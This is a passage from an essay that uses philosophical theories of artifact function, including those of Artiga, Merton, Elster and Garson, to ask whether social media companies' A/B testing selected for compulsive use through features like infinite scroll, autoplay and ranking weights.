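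A persistence theory instead defines an artifact's functions as those of its effects that keep that kind of artifact in existence now. Mobile phones still exist partly because they earn money for the companies that make them, so earning money is one of their functions, whatever their owners think phones are for. If Netflix adopted autoplay to increase viewing time but now keeps it only because viewers expect it, then autoplay's function is to meet that expectation.

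The persistence theory helps people predict what will happen when they try to fix something. If compulsive use does nothing to keep endless feeds going, an engineer who finds a way to reduce it can make the change, and later tests will give the company no reason to reverse it. But if the feed survives partly because of compulsive use, the company's figures will fall, and it will have a reason to undo the change or make up the lost minutes elsewhere. Making the change last would then require altering what the company gains or loses by it. The August settlement took a step in this direction by making Meta's strictest limits depend on its rivals accepting similar ones.

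### Combining intention and history

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* uses both approaches. An effect is a clear case of a function if people have reproduced the thing partly because it has that effect, and someone with control over the thing designs, makes or uses it for that effect. If only one condition is met, the effect is a marginal function. The first four rows of the table are Artiga's examples, and the others apply the theory to feeds and video.

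| Effect | Did someone in control intend it? | Did people reproduce or keep the thing because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hammer drives nails | Yes | Yes |
| An amulet wards off the evil eye | Yes | No, because it can't |
| A totem pole strengthens a group | No | Yes |
| A rock blocks the wind | No | No |
| Netflix's autoplay gets people to watch more | Yes | Apparently |
| Humanized's infinite scroll saves clicks | Yes | Unclear |
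| A feed produces compulsive use | Not shown | Depends on the company's records |

If companies did keep features because of compulsive use, but nobody intended it, compulsive use would be a marginal function like the totem pole's.

Leaving something in place can also count as intending its effects. Artiga describes a person who knows that a neighbour is allergic to some wild plants in the garden and deliberately leaves them uncut. The plants then have the function of annoying the neighbour. A company would be in the same position if it found out which features people couldn't stop using and left them alone to keep the compulsive visits. But another gardener might keep the plants because they are pretty and not care about the allergy. A company might likewise keep a feature for the visits people value and tolerate the compulsive ones. The New Mexico judge's finding that Meta acted "knowingly"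 would be consistent with either reason for keeping a feature.

### Latent functions and the missing mechanism

The totem pole comes from a tradition in sociology. Robert Merton used the term "latent functions" for effects that help a social system adapt or hold together, though the people involved neither intend nor recognise them. This is an attractive way to think about compulsive use in the early years of the News Feed, because the company benefited from it and nobody had to plan it or know about it.

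Merton's definition of "latent" excludes effects that people recognise, so the term fits the later years less well. By 2018, Meta's staff were calling endless scroll "addictive-like", which shows that some of them recognised the effect. They may not have intended it, so compulsive use at Meta from about 2018 was neither clearly latent nor clearly intended.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, thought that sociologists were too quick to explain things by their benefits. To explain a practice by its benefit to some group, one must also identify a feedback mechanism through which the benefit keeps the practice going, and Elster complained that sociologists seldom did. A common argument about social media has the same gap. It holds that the features exist because compulsive use brings in advertising money, without identifying how that money keeps the features in place. A company can benefit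 from something that wasn't the reason for anything it did. Cold weather, for example, probably benefits social media companies by keeping people indoors with their phones.

Product testing can supply the mechanism that Elster demanded, and it leaves records that an investigator can check. The investigator would need to establish that:

1. the feature increased compulsive use
2. the extra compulsive use raised the target metric
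3. the company kept the feature because the metric rose.

Outside researchers can test the first of these, but testing the other two requires the company's test results and launch decisions, which are almost always private.

### A test for selection

Even with all the records, someone would still have to judge how much compulsive use contributed to a company's decision to keep a feature, because most features also produce use that people value. One way is to ask whether the company would have kept the feature without the engagement it gained from compulsive use.

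Suppose a company launches any change that raises time spent by at least 0.5 percent. One variant raises it by 0.6 percent, of which 0.4 points come from compulsive use. Without the compulsive use, the gain would have been 0.2 percent and the company would have dropped the variant. Users therefore have the variant because of the compulsive use it causes, which means compulsive use was selected for.

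Another variant raises time spent by 0.9 percent, of which 0.2 percentage points come from compulsive use. The company would still have launched it with a gain of 0.7 percent, so compulsive use contributed to the gain but wasn't necessary for the launch.

Suppose the variants also leave some people short of sleep. If tired people use the app no more than rested people do, their tiredness adds nothing to time spent, so it played no part in the launch and is a side effect, like the Basset's ear infections. The minutes they spent scrolling after midnight did count towards the gain. And if tired people scroll more the next day because they have no energy for anything else, the lost sleep also helps raise the metric and is no longer just a side effect.

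Engagement without compulsive use could mean two things. It could be the time people spent on the existing design, minus the minutes they didn't want to spend. Or it could be the time they would spend on a design that let them stop when they meant to, which some might use more often because they no longer dreaded losing an hour. The first measure is better for explaining a past decision, because the company based that decision on the figures it had, not those a different design would have produced.

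### Harder cases

Asking whether a company would have launched a variant without the compulsive use can mislead when each part of the gain would have been enough alone. Suppose a variant raises engagement by 1.2 percent, half from compulsive use and half from use people value, and the company would have launched it for either half. If only necessary causes counted, neither half would explain the launch, which can't be right.

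We can avoid this problem by asking how much the compulsive part raised the chance of a launch. A/B tests are noisy, so a variant's measured gain will usually differ a little from its true gain. In the infinite scroll example, with a million users in each group, the standard error was about 0.2 percent of average use. With that standard error and a launch bar of 0.5 percent, the chances of a launch are as follows.

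| True gain | Compulsive part | Chance of launch | Chance without the compulsive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.4 points | 69% | 7% |
| 0.9% | 0.2 points | 98% | 84% |
| 1.2% | 0.6 points | nearly 100% | 69% |
| 0.6% | 0.9 points, while valued use falls by 0.3 | 69% | almost 0% |
| 0.6% | none | 69% | 69% |

Compulsive use raises the chance of a launch by 62 percentage points in the top row and by 14 in the row below it. Where either half alone would have been enough, it raises the chance by 31 points, so it explains part of the result. The fourth row is the worst for users because they get less out of the app, yet the company records a success only because of compulsive use.

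A company may have two variants that pass the bar but room to launch only one. Suppose variant X raises use by 1.0 percent, including 0.4 points of compulsive use, and variant Y raises it by 0.8 percent, including 0.1 points of compulsive use. The company launches X. If it had counted only valued use, it would have launched Y, which gained 0.7 points to X's 0.6. The company's choice therefore selected for compulsive use, even though X would have passed the bar without it.

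Small gains from compulsive use also add up, even if the company didn't need them to justify any single launch. Ten launches like the one that gained 0.9 percent would increase use by about 2 percent through compulsive use alone, but someone who examined each decision separately would find compulsive use unimportant every time.

### Infinite scroll

Microsoft almost certainly did not select for compulsive use when it built infinite scroll for image search, because the team wanted people to find their picture and be done. At Humanized, Atul Varma mentioned that page breaks gave readers a chance to leave, but the company was small, and there is no sign that it tested this.

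The social media companies that adopted infinite scroll later made the important decisions, but the records of those decisions are missing. Nobody outside the companies knows how much infinite scroll increases use, or how much of that increase is compulsive. If a test persuaded any company to replace separate pages with infinite scroll, the company has not published it.

Such a test may never have happened. Once most apps had endless feeds, a designer could have copied the idea because that was how feeds worked. García-Valdecasas and Deacon distinguish between a trait that natural selection has favoured and one that organisms have merely passed on. People inherit the shape of their ears, but most of the variation in shape makes no difference to hearing or to having children. Similarly, a feature can pass from one version of an app to the next without anybody comparing it with an alternative.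 If that is what happened, infinite scroll could produce a great deal of compulsive use even though nobody selected it for that effect.

Later tests could still have given infinite scroll that function. If a company added an end to its feed, saw time spent fall and restored the endless version, that decision would count as selection, whatever the original reason for the design. The most useful document for settling the question would therefore be the results of an experiment that removed infinite scroll, but the New Mexico judgment doesn't mention one.

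### Autoplay

The evidence about autoplay is better. In the trial with 76 Netflix users, people who turned autoplay off watched 21 fewer minutes a day than people who kept it. Even if nine-tenths of those minutes were compulsive, the other two would be about 4 percent of the 50 minutes a day these people had watched before the trial, or eight times a 0.5 percent threshold for launching a feature. Netflix would then have kept autoplay for the two valued minutes alone, so compulsive use contributed to the decision but wasn't needed for it.

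The real figures are less certain, since the trial was small and some of the viewers were asleep, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature with a very large effect. The more a feature increases use, the easier it is for the company to point to a valued part of that increase that would have justified the feature by itself. A strict version of the test is therefore most lenient toward the features with the largest effects.

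A feature's settings are better evidence of whether compulsive use was selected for than the feature's existence is. Netflix had to decide whether autoplay would be on or off by default. People who like autoplay can have it either way, though some would never find the switch. The default matters most for people who wouldn't have chosen autoplay, and a larger share of their extra viewing is probably unwanted. So a company that chose the default by comparing hours watched was more likely to be selecting for compulsive use than one that only decided to offer autoplay.

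The length of the countdown is a similar case. If 10 seconds did produce the most viewing, as the anonymous commenter recalled, the difference between countdown lengths was presumably much smaller than the effect of autoplay as a whole, so a modest amount of compulsive viewing could have put 10 seconds ahead. But 10 seconds might simply have annoyed fewer people. Netflix could check by asking whether the extra viewers at 10 seconds were glad to have seen the next episode.

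The closest thing to a public record of such a choice is testimony that Meta declined, because of its core metrics, to make Instagram's break reminder the default. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, reminders mainly shorten sessions that have already gone on too long. If the model is right about Instagram, much of the use Meta was protecting was compulsive. The testimony doesn't include how large a loss Meta expected, or how much of it would have come from people leaving because the reminder annoyed them.

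### Ranking weights

Facebook's ranking is better documented than autoplay or infinite scroll, but most of the documents are about harms other than compulsive use. The "bad for the world" experiment shows the feedback Elster asked for, but it measured objectionable posts rather than use that people regretted.

Activity didn't change when Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, so engagement probably can't explain why the weight lasted as long as it did. The weight's harmful effects seem to have persisted for years without anyone having selected for them.

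YouTube may already have the records needed to apply the test to its ranking. It estimates "valued watchtime" from viewers' ratings. If it logged those estimates alongside total watch time in its A/B tests, an analyst could reassess years of launches by valued minutes alone and see which changes would have failed. Meta could do something similar with the estimates of problematic use that it was making from teenagers' behaviour by 2022. Neither company has published such an analysis.

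| Decision | Does it add use? | Is some of that use compulsive? | Why did the company decide as it did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing pages with an endless feed | Probably, but no published trial | Some users say so, including Raskin | No public record |
| Offering autoplay on Netflix | Yes, in a small trial | Probably, for a minority | An anonymous comment and the company's own announcements |
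| Leaving Instagram's break reminder off by default | Apparently, since Meta expected a loss | Probably | Testimony that core metrics decided it |
| Keeping the weight on angry reactions | No, by the time Facebook removed it | Not measured | Internal memos that describe caution and disagreement |

### The objection that the metric recorded only time

A process can select for a property that nobody measures, so a company could have selected for compulsive use even if its tests measured only minutes and nobody knew which minutes were compulsive. A baker might try small changes to a cake recipe, keep whichever version sells best, and have a much sweeter cake after fifty rounds. If people bought it because it was sweet, then she selected for sweetness, although she looked only at sales. The same is true of the version of Sober's toy in which green dye shrinks the balls.

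The company's reply has some force, because a rule based on time spent counts a compulsive minute the same as a valued one. Which kind it selects for depends on which is easier to get. Making a feed more worthwhile may require better posts, which the company doesn't write, while an engineer can remove a stopping point in a few days. That is a reason to suspect that compulsive minutes were often easier to get, but someone would need to examine a large set of launches to find out.

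A more philosophical version of the reply starts from the fact that a statement about what someone wants can become false when one description of a thing is replaced with another that is equally accurate. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but didn't want to marry his mother, though they were the same woman. Sober recounts Jerry Fodor's claim that the same is true of statements about selection for a trait. If so, even if a company selected for minutes and those minutes were compulsive, it doesn't follow that the company selected for compulsion. Critics also need the claim that people stayed *because* they found it hard to stop, which experiments can support or refute.

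### The objection that both descriptions are true

Another objection is that "time spent" and "compulsive use" aren't rival answers. Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies, and philosophers disagree about whether its eyes evolved to detect small dark moving things, flies, or food. Some have used Sober's distinction to pick one answer and reject the others. Choosing between them is a mistake, because a frog gets food by catching flies, and catches flies by snapping at small dark things that move, so all three answers describe one process in different degrees of detail.

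The same may be true of feeds. Suppose a company made more money by selling more advertisements, sold more advertisements by getting users to spend more time on the feed, and got them to spend more time by making it harder to stop. Then it selected for all of these, and a spokesman who says "we only selected for time spent" is giving a true but less detailed description. The company didn't select for users' tiredness the next morning, because it gained nothing from making them tired.

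This objection is largely right, and it removes one of the companies' easier defences. The counterfactual test is still necessary, since time spent can rise because people can't easily stop or because they are enjoying themselves. The company selected for time spent in every example with a launch bar of 0.5 percent, including the one with no compulsive use. Whether it also selected for compulsive use depends on how much of the gain came from people who couldn't easily stop, which the test is designed to measure.

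### The objection that keeping is not copying

Theories of function based on natural selection usually require reproduction, as when zebras have offspring. An app that keeps autoplay from one day to the next hasn't reproduced. If functions require copying, a feature that a company merely keeps might not have a function.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defends his view that outlasting a rival is enough to give something a function, and uses the brain as his main example. Connections between nerve cells compete, even though they don't have offspring. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in the visual part of its brain come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so the covered eye loses its connections because the open eye's connections drive them out, not simply because they go unused. Garson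 concludes that the function of a surviving connection is whatever it did that let it replace its rival. An A/B test is a similar contest between two versions.

Garson presents this as a theory of biological functions and doesn't claim that it covers artifacts, so the comparison is only an analogy. That may not matter much, because engineers copy a feature's code into each new release and rival companies copy its design. Artiga points out that artifacts nearly always depend on someone else to copy them, and doesn't think this counts against their having functions. He also doubts that an artifact needs competitors to have a function. An umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if nobody had ever made a different kind. On that view, a company that copied infinite scroll because it held people's attention gave it the function of holding attention, even if the company never ran a test.

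Critics of Garson's theory have also complained that it allows one thing to have two opposed functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue food and sex, but through learning it can acquire the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of both. Garson accepts this and thinks it makes the theory more interesting. Allowing opposed functions is useful for describing infinite scroll, which may exist both because it saves people effort and because it keeps them longer than they wanted.

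### The objection that companies wanted engagement all along

The objections so far come mostly from people who doubt that compulsive use was selected for. Sean Parker's account suggests the opposite objection, that describing the history as selection makes it sound too innocent. If Facebook set out to consume people's time and succeeded, then its features did what the company intended, and their intended and selected functions were the same.

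This may well be correct for engagement. Netflix's autoplay, for example, seems to meet both of Artiga's conditions. The idea of a modest aim with unintended results fits Raskin and Brichter much better than the people who later ran product tests.

But executives could want engagement without wanting compulsive use. If Zuckerberg meant it when he called time spent a proxy for value, then the proxy wrongly counted compulsive use as valuable, and the company's tests were selecting for something he didn't want. If executives cared only about time spent, the result matched their aims, though not what users wanted. Different executives may have had different motives, but their motives wouldn't change what the tests selected for.

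### Why a function is not an excuse

Calling compulsive use a function of a feed doesn't justify it. Philosophers say that a thing is "supposed to" perform its function, but in a very limited sense. Garson means only that the thing can fail to perform it, and says that this has nothing to do with values or ethics. Eaton, following Millikan, makes the same point about artifacts. A thumbscrew that doesn't hurt is defective, but nobody has a duty to fix it. If holding people past the point where they wanted to stop is a function of some feed, then a version that let them stop when they wanted to would be malfunctioning, even though most of its users would be better off.

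A function also doesn't have to benefit the individual it affects. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, who think that functions must benefit someone, give the example of a worker bee that dies defending its colony, which benefits the colony but not the bee. Compulsive use can likewise benefit a company while its users lose their evenings, although the bee, unlike the users, is defending its relatives.

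Calling compulsive use a side effect doesn't excuse the company, as the New Mexico judge's comparison with factory smoke shows. A company that never selected for lost sleep, but learned of it from its own research and did nothing, can be blamed for that decision.
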